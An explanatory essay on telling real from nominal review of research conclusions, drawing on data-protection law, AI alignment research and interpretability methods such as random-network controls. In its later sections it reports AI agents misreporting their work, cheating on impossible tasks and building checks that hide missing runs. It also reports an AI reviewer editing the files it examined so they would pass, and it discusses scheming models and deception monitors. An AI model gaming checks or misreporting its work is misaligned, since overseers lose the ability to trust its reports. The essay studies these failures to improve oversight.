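# How to tell real review from nominal review when research conclusions cannot be checked quickly

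## What nominal review is and why research conclusions hide it

In a review, someone other than the author examines a piece of work, usually before other people rely on it. Journals, software companies, regulators and AI laboratories all use review, and it normally ends in a verdict to approve the work, reject it or send it back. In nominal review, also called rubber-stamping, the reviewer would have approved whatever the author handed in. In real review, a material change in the evidence or the argument could change the verdict. Inadequate review, which is easy to confuse with either, is review in which the reviewer makes an effort but could not have found the fault because they lacked knowledge, time, tools or access to the data.

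In many kinds of work, nominal review is discovered even when nobody is looking for it. An engineer who approves every change to a program without reading it will eventually approve one that makes the program crash. Nominal review of research conclusions may never be discovered this way. Conclusions here are what researchers take their results to mean, as distinct from the results themselves.

Suppose an AI research agent reports that a language model refuses 90 out of 100 harmful requests, but only 40 when one component of the network is switched off. The agent concludes that this component produces the refusals. The conclusion could be false even if both numbers are right. Switching the component off might have damaged the model's general ability to write, so that it now outputs garbled text, which the scoring script does not count as refusal.

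Three reviewers approve the report. Anna reads the summary, sees a large effect and approves, as she did with the previous sixty reports. Boris spends an afternoon rerunning the script and recomputing the percentages, but he has never worked on experiments of this kind and doesn't think to check whether the model's answers are garbled. Clara asks for fifty of the answers, finds them fluent and approves. She would have sent the report back if she had found gibberish.

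All three reviewers are recorded as having approved the report. Its conclusion happens to be correct, so no later event will reveal a difference between them either. They differ only in what they would have done with another report, which an approval does not record.

Boris's case also shows that the categories depend on the fault in question. A wrong percentage would have changed his verdict, so his review of the arithmetic was real, but his review of the interpretation was inadequate. The remedy depends on the category. Anna may need fewer reports, or a reason to care. Boris needs training or a better-informed colleague, because a second afternoon would probably not help him.

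### Token human involvement in law

European data-protection regulators have already tried to distinguish real review from nominal review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on people. An organisation could try to avoid this restriction by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends, but under the regulators' guidance, a decision is still automated if the employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. Oversight counts only when the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

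The United Kingdom has since put the idea into law. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Act's test for the intelligence services is much weaker and depends on whether the process includes an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision. An officer who presses an approval button without reading anything would pass the intelligence-services test but fail the general one.

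What makes involvement meaningful is the subject of draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making) has five criteria. The human should:

- assess the decision at a point where the assessment can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
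- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants these applied to every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. Organisations should also keep a record of how the human took part.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a companion report on recruitment, describes a case that applies well to research. A hiring tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as rubber-stamped and therefore as solely automated. The same person using the same tool can thus give some items real review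 and others nominal review. Most of the employers the ICO spoke to believed that their tools merely supported human decisions, but the ICO found evidence against this.

Courts have also asked for proof. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, even though Uber said that a risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand after a fraud signal. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, an English account of the judgment, reports that Uber had not shown that this work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) also reports that the court rejected Uber's argument that it had a "human in the loop".

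The legal criteria cover both reviewers who lack authority or discretion, and so can only review nominally, and reviewers who lack training, and so will review inadequately. These failures are better kept apart when the work is research. More importantly, the law deals with decisions about people, who can complain about them. UK law gives people the right to contest a solely automated decision and to obtain human intervention. The Dutch regulator's investigation into Uber's automated deactivations began with complaints from 171 individuals, according to National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*. The regulator fined Uber €825 million in August 2026, and Reuters reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) that Uber would appeal. A driver knows whether he committed fraud, but a mistaken account of what a network component does has no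 such victim, so nobody can tell from experience that the reviewer got it wrong.

### When a benchmark is the judge

The complaining driver supplies ground truth, though imperfectly. Fast ground truth is an independent, trustworthy answer that arrives soon enough to check the reviewer's verdict. Some AI research has a good deal of it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes work from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic in which AI agents did alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The agents, built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train smaller models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

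An agent reads the literature, proposes a training method, trains a model for about half an hour and submits it to a separate evaluator. For each benchmark (a standard test with a fixed scoring rule) the evaluator computes how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If training raises the model's score from 0.60 to 0.80 and the optimum is 1, the method has closed half the gap. The agent's overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that leaves any benchmark at its baseline scores zero. The evaluator also disqualifies any method that clearly damages the model's general abilities. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw.

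Here it hardly matters whether anyone found the agent's write-up persuasive, because a bad idea gets a low score within hours however well it is written. Chen and colleagues still use a reviewer to check what the score cannot measure. Before training, another instance of Claude reads the code and rejects methods that use evaluation data or copy a stronger model's outputs.

No evaluator scores the conclusions of the same work. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups performed about equally. From this result, they suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how good the human ideas were, how the instructions framed them and how well seven types of failure represent alignment research as a whole. The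 agents' best methods also beat the best human proposals, but Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not iterate on their proposals and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. A reader has to work out these caveats or take them from the text.

An explanation in interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do, is in the same position, because there is no designer's manual to compare it with. A researcher can test the explanation's predictions, as Clara did, but only by thinking of the right experiment and running it. The conclusion that a model is safe to release is even harder to check against a known answer.

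### The argument that these errors will be hard to spot

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute give the fullest account of why this matters for research done by AI in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026). They criticize a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish that the next generation is safe. Each round produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). They set aside sabotage by the agents and argue that honest agents and diligent humans could still produce an assessment that is convincing and badly wrong.

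Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzziness alone does little harm. People are good at judging whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can state exactly what makes it one. The problem is with what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement of the output is also systematically flawed. Deciding what a paper's findings imply for the safety of a future model can be such a task.

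Science has always contained such tasks, and people have often judged them poorly. Most nineteenth-century physicists accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. Physics recovered because later work kept conflicting with the error. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on the same correction, since people may deploy a model because of an over-optimistic safety assessment before anyone finds the mistake.

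Their argument rests mostly on two hard-to-supervise tasks: inferring a model's real disposition from proxies such as honesty tests, and adding up evidence whose errors are correlated. They imagine ten papers that each indicate that a new model is not scheming but share one unexamined assumption. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. The model starts with a 50% chance of scheming. Each paper is certain to come out favourable if the model is not scheming, and has a 50% chance of doing so if it is. Ten favourable papers, treated as independent, lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten papers would come out favourable whether or not the model is scheming, the probability is about 9%. A reviewer could check every paper properly, find no fault, and still approve a combined estimate that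 is badly wrong.

Human researchers make these errors too. Bowkis and colleagues offer five reasons why errors in AI-produced research may be harder to spot:

- Developers train AI systems on human approval, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones human judges miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not, and reviewers do not look for them. An agent might name a file scheming_test.py and so tip off the very model under test.
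- Agents share weights, training data and training processes, which makes their errors more correlated than those of separate human teams (and an AI reviewer of similar origin may share them).
- The volume of research grows, and with it the number of hidden dependencies among the findings behind an assessment.
- Some solutions may rest on arguments that humans cannot follow at all.

Most of these lead to inadequate review. Volume also leads to nominal review. Bowkis and colleagues add that reviewers facing large quantities of AI-generated work may be pressured to get through it quickly. An organisation could therefore have both problems, and reducing the workload would solve only one of them.

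Bowkis and colleagues argue from examples and do not compare how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written and human-written research. The figures they cite come from developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed such a task in 29% of samples. These results show that models produce misleading work, but the testers knew that the tasks were impossible, so the results are little help in judging which errors get past a reviewer. Bowkis and colleagues also grant that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They propose an experiment to measure this, in which one team hides errors in a body of research and another tries to find them. Until somebody runs it at scale, the optimisation point seems the strongest of the five, since it follows from how developers train the models,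 and the point about arguments beyond human understanding is the most speculative.

### Claims that are unsafe to test, and claims that are merely hard to test

Feedback can be dangerous as well as slow. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the same institute, describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Testing a new drug on patients is very informative but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in patients. Griffin thinks the trade-off is fairly mild for research that makes AI more capable. A research idea is hard to judge in isolation, but benchmark scores or profits eventually show whether it was good, and a failed attempt costs only money. Alignment may have no comparable test that is both informative and safe. Nobody can release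 a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then adjust the training. The safe alternative is to ask human evaluators whether the work looks good, but their judgments may be unreliable.

Griffin presents this as a possibility and says much depends on whether researchers can find alignment tasks whose feedback is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. Chen and colleagues provide evidence that some exist, at least for failures that already have benchmarks. But nobody should directly test whether a model more capable than any before it will behave well once it has the chance to do serious harm.

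The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose 2025 proposal helped inspire the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, is more hopeful about what people can evaluate. He distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader can evaluate a string theory textbook by learning the physics and checking the contents, or by looking at who wrote it and how. Most judgements mix the two. A detective finds a detailed, consistent alibi convincing partly because an ordinary person supplied it. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligence. Whether a review was real is a question about process, and it becomes pressing when the person asking cannot check the output.

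Carlsmith also divides research by how people evaluate it. In the easiest group, someone checks whether a number went up. The middle group is ordinary empirical science, with experiments, hypotheses and predictions that can fail. The hardest group is conceptual research, which makes no testable prediction yet and has no formal proof, so people can only think about whether it is right. He thinks they have a poor record at this, for instance in philosophy and political debate. But he places much of alignment research in the middle group, and thinks it is better off than biology because researchers can read and alter every part of a network and repeat experiments quickly. He counts interpretability among the fields where experiments work well. He also expects empirical work to help with conceptual research. For example, researchers could put deliberate errors into philosophical arguments to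 see whether an oversight method catches them, though this works less well where experts cannot agree on what counts as an error.

How far Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues disagree depends on how much of a safety conclusion rests on experiments that can fail. Carlsmith observes that engineers certify rockets and nuclear plants from a rich empirical understanding, without learning each lesson from a disaster. Bowkis and colleagues would reply that somebody still has to judge how far the experiments carry over to a new and more capable system, and that this judgement is the fuzzy part. Carlsmith trusts the process only if scheming has been ruled out, because a scheming model could tamper with the evidence about its behaviour. His optimism seems well founded for ordinary interpretability claims, but it is about what a reviewer could check, and a reviewer may not check it. Anna could have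 seen the same fifty answers as Clara, but she did not ask for them.

### Why escape rates say little

People usually judge a quality check by its escape rate, the share of approved items later found to be faulty. This works where most faults are eventually found. Suppose 40 of 200 submissions are faulty. A nominal reviewer approves all 200, while a good reviewer rejects 30 of the faulty ones and approves the other 170, including 10 that are faulty. If the submissions are software and 90% of faults show up within a year, the nominal reviewer's escape rate will be about 18% (36 of 200) and the good reviewer's about 5% (9 of 170). A manager would see the difference without any special test.

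Now suppose the submissions are research conclusions, and only 1% of their faults come to light within a year. These numbers are again invented, and the true share is unknown. The nominal reviewer has a 67% chance of a year in which no faults come to light, and the good reviewer has a 90% chance. A manager who began at even odds between the two and then saw such a year should move only to 57% in favour of the good reviewer. A low count fits no review almost as well as it fits good review. It also fits a case where the authors made few mistakes and the reviewer contributed nothing.

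Waiting longer for faults to surface helps less with research conclusions than with programs. A faulty program fails whoever is watching, but a fault in a conclusion surfaces only when a later researcher re-examines it, and researchers seldom re-examine what a colleague has approved. If the later researchers would also have missed the fault the first time, more years add little. An organisation in which nobody looks closely at anything will therefore have an excellent escape rate, because nobody finds the faults that its reviewers missed.

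## Setting out what a real review would have to check

To say that a reviewer skipped something, a person must first say what the review should have contained. Anna's review of the refusal experiment left something out, but only someone who knew that garbled text could produce the same percentages could have named it. The person judging a review should therefore list the checks that the conclusion needs before opening the review, because with hindsight anyone can think of one more experiment that a reviewer might have demanded.

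In this invented case, an AI research agent studies a company's chat model with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can name, such as legal language. The agent obtains 16,000 features and searches for the one that best separates two sets of transcripts: 200 in which the model was told to conceal a product's faults and 200 in which it answered honestly. Feature 4217 is active in 92% of the deceptive transcripts and 6% of the honest ones. When the agent switches the feature off, the model lies on 50% of test questions instead of 80%. The agent concludes that feature 4217 represents intent to deceive, and that monitoring it would reveal deception once the model is in use. A reviewer writes "convincing" and approves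 the work.

### Splitting the conclusion

The agent's conclusion is too large to check all at once, but it depends on five smaller questions. A reviewer can settle some of them now by running something, while others also need judgement.

| Question | Can a reviewer settle it now? | Work a real review would leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Do the data and code exist, and do they give the reported numbers? | Yes | A log of the reviewer's own run, with the reported and reproduced figures side by side |
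| Does the explanation predict when the feature is active on unseen text? | Yes | The new passages, the predictions and the score, plus the score for a randomised network |
| Does removing the feature do more than removing random ones? | Yes | The random features, the result for each, and a sample of the model's answers |
| Which rival explanations fit? | Partly: tests can exclude a named rival, but nobody can prove that the list is complete | A list of rivals with a test or an argument against each |
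| Does the finding carry over to deployment? | Partly: false alarms are measurable, missed deceptions mostly are not | Labelled alarms from ordinary conversations, and a written argument that the tests resemble real use |

The reviewer does not have to do all this work personally. If the agent has already compared the feature with random ones, opening those results and checking a few of them may be enough. Before each check, it helps to write down which outcome would change the verdict.

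The list also depends on how much the author claims. "Feature 4217 may be worth a closer look" only suggests further work, so a reviewer has to check little more than the first row, while the agent's claim about deployment requires checking all five.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits conclusions in a similar way for unsolved scientific problems. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated what each would have to establish to succeed. An AI system drafted these conditions as small separate questions, and the scientists corrected the drafts, making 112 edits to the questions and task descriptions. Nine AI agents then wrote 15 papers each, and an AI judge answered the questions for all 135 papers.

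To test the judge, Lee and colleagues had scientists assess some of the papers themselves. The judge agreed with all 41 of their judgements on whether a paper had met its goal, but no paper satisfied all of its scientist's conditions, so much of the agreement may be about failures. The prepared questions covered 75% of the scientists' criticisms of general scientific quality, and the judge agreed with 64% of those covered. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how it had motivated the new method. The judge had found plenty of comparisons with earlier work and counted that as enough. Splitting a conclusion into parts makes much of it checkable, but somebody still has to judge whether the argument is coherent.

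### Whether the data and code exist and run

It makes sense to start here because the other checks are pointless if the 400 transcripts do not exist or the 92% came from somewhere else. Both worries are realistic with AI-written research. The judge used by Lee and colleagues found that 114 of the 135 papers failed at least one integrity question. In 90 of them the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. (A paper could fail in several ways.) Separately, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records that the task required, such as training logs or a timestamped plan.

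The counts have some caveats. A single failed question was enough to fail a paper. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents and had the best results. Of its 15 papers, 11 passed on integrity and none had mismatches between paper and code. Six of the other agents never passed. The scientists who checked the judge were asked about goals, weaknesses and quality, but not specifically whether papers matched their logs. The problems also came from fields such as quantum computing and materials science, so the rates in interpretability could differ. Still, two in three papers did not match their own code, and a reviewer who reads only the paper is assuming that the code matches.

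Rerunning the author's own checks may not help a reviewer. Lee and colleagues describe an agent, Claude Fable 5, that planned a set of experiments at two settings but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then built a completeness check from that program's list instead of the original plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and a reviewer who repeated it would have got the same result.

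For the deception feature, the reviewer should count the transcripts, run the code on a clean machine, and recompute the four percentages from all the data, because an agent may have used only part of it without saying so. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written study of how a model completes acronyms. The agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but a rerun on the full dataset gave 0.72, because the agent had used only the first 20 examples and had not mentioned it. The correct figure was better, so there was no sign that the agent was trying to flatter the result, but the report still described a calculation that the agent had not performed.

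### Whether the explanation predicts activations on unseen text

To explain a feature is to predict when it will be active, and a reviewer can score that prediction on text that played no part in finding the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three ways of scoring, each of which gives the explanation to a language model and has it guess:

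- In simulation, the language model estimates how active the feature will be on each token (a word or piece of a word). The score is the correlation between the estimates and the real activations. This is accurate but expensive.
- In detection, it picks out the passages that activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marks are on the tokens that really activate the feature.

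Detection and fuzzing scores are usually the chance that the language model ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

Suppose the label "intent to deceive" scores 0.86 for feature 4217. The reviewer should first check whether the text used for scoring was new. According to the judge in the study by Lee and colleagues, agents had used held-out data during development in 23 of the 135 submissions, and a score on such data partly measures memory. The reviewer should also look at the passages on which the feature was inactive. If they are all recipes and football reports, the language model could reach 0.86 with a label as vague as "something to do with dishonesty". Including honest discussions of fraud would make the test harder and more informative.

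### Running the same method on a random network

To judge whether 0.86 is a good score, a reviewer also needs to know what score the same procedure would give when there is nothing to find. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

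*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from that experiment and argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Its equivalent of the salmon is a neural network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so if a method finds an attractive explanation there too, an attractive explanation is not evidence that a network has learned something. The control goes back to a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. According to the 2025 paper, the maps could still look plausible after the researchers randomised the network's weights.

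Heap and colleagues applied the control to sparse autoencoders. They took language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made several randomised versions of each. They trained autoencoders on all the versions, had a language model explain 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The method can still give low scores, since a version that received fresh noise in place of each token scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, so the control does not catch every problem in every model.

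This seems to be because a random network still passes on information about which token it has received. Features in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which made them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features were becoming more abstract, but in random networks it did not. They say that autoencoders may well find meaningful features in trained networks, but that a high average score does not show that they do.

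The deceptive transcripts all contain an instruction to conceal faults, and the honest ones do not. Suppose the reviewer randomises the chat model's weights, trains a new autoencoder and repeats the agent's search. The best feature might be active in 97% of the deceptive transcripts and 2% of the honest ones because it responds to the word "conceal". Feature 4217 could still represent intent to deceive, but its rates of 92% and 6% would no longer be a reason to think so, and a real reviewer would send the report back.

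The control has to include the same search. The agent picked the best of 16,000 features, so comparing that feature with an arbitrary one from a random network would bias the comparison in its favor.

With several random networks, the comparison becomes an ordinary significance test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the formula:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (number of random networks + 1)

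If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. If two match it, p is 3/21, or about 0.14. The time needed depends on the method. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so 20 would take about 240 hours. A reviewer with less time could run two or three. That is too few for significance at 0.05, but if all of them match the real network, the reviewer has learned that the result does not distinguish it from these random networks.

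Other controls take less work and test for different things. A reviewer could shuffle the labels "deceptive" and "honest" among the 400 transcripts and search again. With 16,000 features to choose from, the best one might be active in 60% of one arbitrary group and 40% of the other. This would show how much separation the search produces by chance, and 92% against 6% is far more than that. But shuffling would miss the problem with "conceal", because it also breaks the link between the labels and the instruction. The reviewer could also randomise the network but keep its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each input token. This would show how much of the result was already present in the words.

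*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments with probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property from a network's activations. Each experiment compared probes on a trained network with probes on 100 randomised networks. Probes for whether a film review was positive did far better than random guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. Probes for parts of speech were distinguishable only in the middle layers. For the latitude and longitude of place names, the embeddings already held much of the information, but by the final layers of the model Pythia-160m, probes did clearly better on the trained network than on the random ones. A real finding can therefore survive this control, though often with a smaller effect than the original comparison suggested.

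Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network but froze parts of the autoencoder at random values, or let them change only slightly. If the usual measures show that an autoencoder has learned the network's features, these restricted versions should score much worse than fully trained ones. Their scores were close: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could explain the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for how well single features matched known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for how precisely researchers could edit the network's behaviour.

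Korznikov and colleagues also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data whose 3,200 true features they had chosen. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

The result for crippled autoencoders is somewhat weaker as criticism than it looks. In one of the three versions, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That still lets it move by up to about 37 degrees, enough to learn a good deal from the data. The result on artificial data is harder to dismiss, because the right answer was known.

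### Whether removing the feature does more than removing random ones

A feature can be active whenever the model deceives without helping to cause the deception. Switching the feature off tests whether it helps, and in the invented case, switching off feature 4217 lowered the model's rate of lying from 80% to 50%. But interfering with a network often changes its behaviour, so the reviewer needs to know what happens when the agent switches off other features. The 30-point fall would be unusual if none of 99 random features lowered the rate by more than five points, but not if ten of them lowered it by 30 points or more.

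The random features should be about as active as the one under study. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given text, and removing an inactive feature has no effect, so almost any active feature would look important compared with unmatched random ones.

Bai and colleagues found a study whose own results fail this test. An AI agent had investigated how a model recognises questions it cannot answer, and claimed to have found the responsible circuit, a set of components that together do a job. The agent's validation results, which any reviewer could read, showed that removing the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. In another AI-written study, the agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a proposed circuit, although the circuit on its own reproduced −4.2% of the behaviour it was meant to explain.

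Even if the effect is large, the reviewer needs to read the model's answers. Feature 4217 might help the model follow instructions of any kind, and because the model was instructed to lie, removing the feature would make it lie less. The reviewer could tell the model to answer in French or in rhyme and see whether removing the feature makes it worse at that too.

A small effect is also ambiguous. Networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so when researchers remove one, the others can compensate. A feature that contributes to deception might therefore appear to do nothing. Removing suspected pathways together as well as separately can help, but the reviewer has to think of the right combination.

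### Which rival explanations fit

By this point the reviewer will have noticed that "intent to deceive" is one of several descriptions that fit the agent's transcripts. Some rivals suggest their own tests:

- The feature responds to words in the instruction. The reviewer can reword the instruction, or analyse only the model's answers.
- It responds to the subject of dishonesty. It should then be active when the model honestly explains how a fraud worked.
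- It responds to false statements. It should then be active when the model is sincerely mistaken.
- It responds to playing a part. It should then be active when a user asks for a story with a lying character, although nobody is deceived.
- It responds to unusual instructions. The French and rhyme tests apply here too.

The second and fourth tests need only a few dozen new prompts each. The third is harder because the reviewer must know that the model believed its mistake, and asking the model is an unreliable way to find out. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "intent", which means more than "active when the model says what it has reason to think false", and none of the agent's experiments measured that extra part. A real review might approve a narrower conclusion, for example that the feature is active when the model is instructed to mislead a customer.

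*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is mainly concerned with rival explanations like these. It argues that the data researchers collect often fit more than one explanation, and that collecting more data of the same kind will not settle which is right. With methods that look for patterns, such as probes and autoencoders, many descriptions can fit the same activations. With methods that intervene, several different mechanisms may each be sufficient for the behaviour, so whichever one a researcher tests will look like the answer. The paper recommends restricting in advance what counts as an explanation, running more targeted interventions, and reporting all the explanations that remain.

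One objection is that scientists in every field face rival theories and generally prefer the simplest. The paper partly accepts this, but cites work on small networks in which many incompatible circuits remained after researchers selected for both accuracy and small size. Simplicity would not settle the deception case either, because "responds to the word conceal" is simpler than "intent to deceive" and could still be wrong.

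A reviewer who missed a rival explanation may still have done a real review, since nobody can list them all. But a reviewer who considered none has no basis for calling the conclusion "convincing". If the reviewer considered some and missed others, someone who knows the field has to judge which ones a competent reviewer would have raised.

### Whether the finding carries over to deployment

The agent's final claim is that watching feature 4217 would reveal deception in use. A reviewer can check part of this at once with arithmetic. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive and that the feature behaves exactly as it did in the agent's transcripts. Among 100,000 conversations, it would be active in 92 of the 100 deceptive ones and 5,994 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about 1.5% of the alarms would be real. The feature might still be useful as a first filter if someone can review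 all 6,086 flagged conversations, but this is much weaker than what most readers would take from the agent's conclusion.

The company can also measure the rate of false alarms directly. A reviewer could run the monitor on 10,000 ordinary conversations and read a sample of those it flags. A rate of 20% instead of 6% would probably be enough to decide the question.

Missed deceptions are much harder to count. All 200 deceptive transcripts came from a model that was following an instruction, whereas a company would most want to catch deception that nobody asked for. There may be no collection of known examples of that kind to test against. Training a model to deceive on its own initiative could produce some, but that model may not resemble the deployed one. The feature's meaning may also change when the company next updates the model, so the reviewer can ask for the test to be repeated after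 each update. The reviewer still has to judge how closely instructed lying resembles uninstructed deception, and a real review would explain the reasons for that judgment so that other people can challenge them.

### What an AI reviewer found in thirty interpretability studies

Bai and colleagues have tried to automate much of this checking. Their system, MechEvalAgent, is built on the coding agent Claude Code. It receives a study's plan, code, data and report, and separate agents work through a checklist of yes-or-no items. Some items cover consistency, such as whether the conclusions match the recorded results and whether the effects are large enough to matter. Others cover whether the code runs, whether repeating the study gives results within 5% of the original, and whether the finding holds for a new model or new data. The agent that repeats the study is not allowed to see the report,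 since it might copy the conclusions.

Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 pieces of interpretability research: ten AI-written replications of published work, ten AI investigations of open questions, and ten code repositories from human researchers. A human expert applied the same checklist to each, which included rerunning the code, and took 2.2 hours on average. The replications took about an hour and the human repositories more than three hours. MechEvalAgent usually needed less than half an hour for AI-written work and about an hour for the rest.

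The human experts found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these, or 77%, and reported 51 more. Most of the extra ones concerned reproducibility and generalisation, which take people a long time to check. Among the 20 that only humans found was a figure of +0.13 that an AI-written report had presented as an average over a whole task, when it came from translation alone. Counting passes as well as failures, the system agreed with the experts on more than 80% of judgements. (The overlap between the two lists can also be used to estimate how many faults neither side found.)

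Bai and colleagues also tested two weaker versions, one that saw only the written report and one that could read all the files but not run the code. Agreement with the human experts fell to about 45% on average, and these versions failed too many items. A high rejection rate is therefore no proof of real review, because a reviewer who has only the text may reject work for reasons that have little to do with whether it is right.

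The figure of 51 is uncertain. All three human experts were authors of the paper, and only one of them examined each study, so there is no measure of how often two people would have agreed. That makes it hard to say whether 80% is high. The authors also rated the quality of the system's assessments at more than 4.7 out of 5, but they rated only the first of its three runs, and no outsider confirmed that the extra failures were real. An item counted as failed if any of the three runs failed it, which gave the system more chances to find a failure than the human had. Some disagreements were about wording, such as whether repeated blocks of code are redundant. The paper's appendix also gives an average of 4.57 failures per study that only the system found, which would make about 137 in total, not 51.

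In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was examining so that they would pass, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access. It also tended to use ambiguities in the checklist to avoid a negative verdict. An organisation that uses an AI reviewer should at least keep the original files where the reviewer cannot edit them.

The evidence shows that an agent can do much of the work in the first row of the table, and probably some of the work in the third. There is less evidence about the other rows. The checklist has no item on random networks or rival explanations, and a single successful example is enough to pass the items on generalisation. The claim about feature 4217 could therefore pass every item before anyone had looked for a similar feature in a random network. Bai and colleagues mention that the system seemed to notice more problems when they removed the checklist,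 although they did not measure this.

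## Reading review times, logs and approval rates

Once someone has listed the checks a conclusion needs, they can compare the list with a record of what the reviewer did, if one exists. This record, the review trace, includes times, files opened, code run and questions sent. Most organisations will look at it first because software can collect it for every review with almost no effort, but it is easy to misread.

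Suppose the log shows that the reviewer who wrote "convincing" about feature 4217 had the 6,000-word report open for 3 minutes and 10 seconds, opened none of the 400 transcripts and ran no code. Nobody reads 1,900 words a minute, so unless the reviewer already knew the work, the approval did not come from reading it.

Suppose we have logs for the three people who approved the refusal experiment. Boris's is the fullest, with four hours of activity, a rerun script and a table of recomputed percentages. Clara's shows twenty minutes of activity and one request for fifty of the model's answers. A manager who ranked them by effort would put Boris first, although only Clara made the check that could have exposed the fault. A log can therefore show that someone did too little for a real review, but extensive activity doesn't show that the review was adequate.

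### What to record

| Trace | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from opening the work to the verdict | There was too little time to read it | The reviewer had read a draft, or left the file open over lunch |
| Files opened | Evidence the reviewer never looked at | Opening a file is not reading it |
| Code run | Whether the reviewer could have noticed numbers that do not reproduce | The author's own script may repeat the author's mistake |
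| Questions sent | Doubts the reviewer tried to settle | Questions asked in conversation leave no record |
| Changes requested | Reviews that altered the work before approval | A spelling correction counts as much as a missing control |
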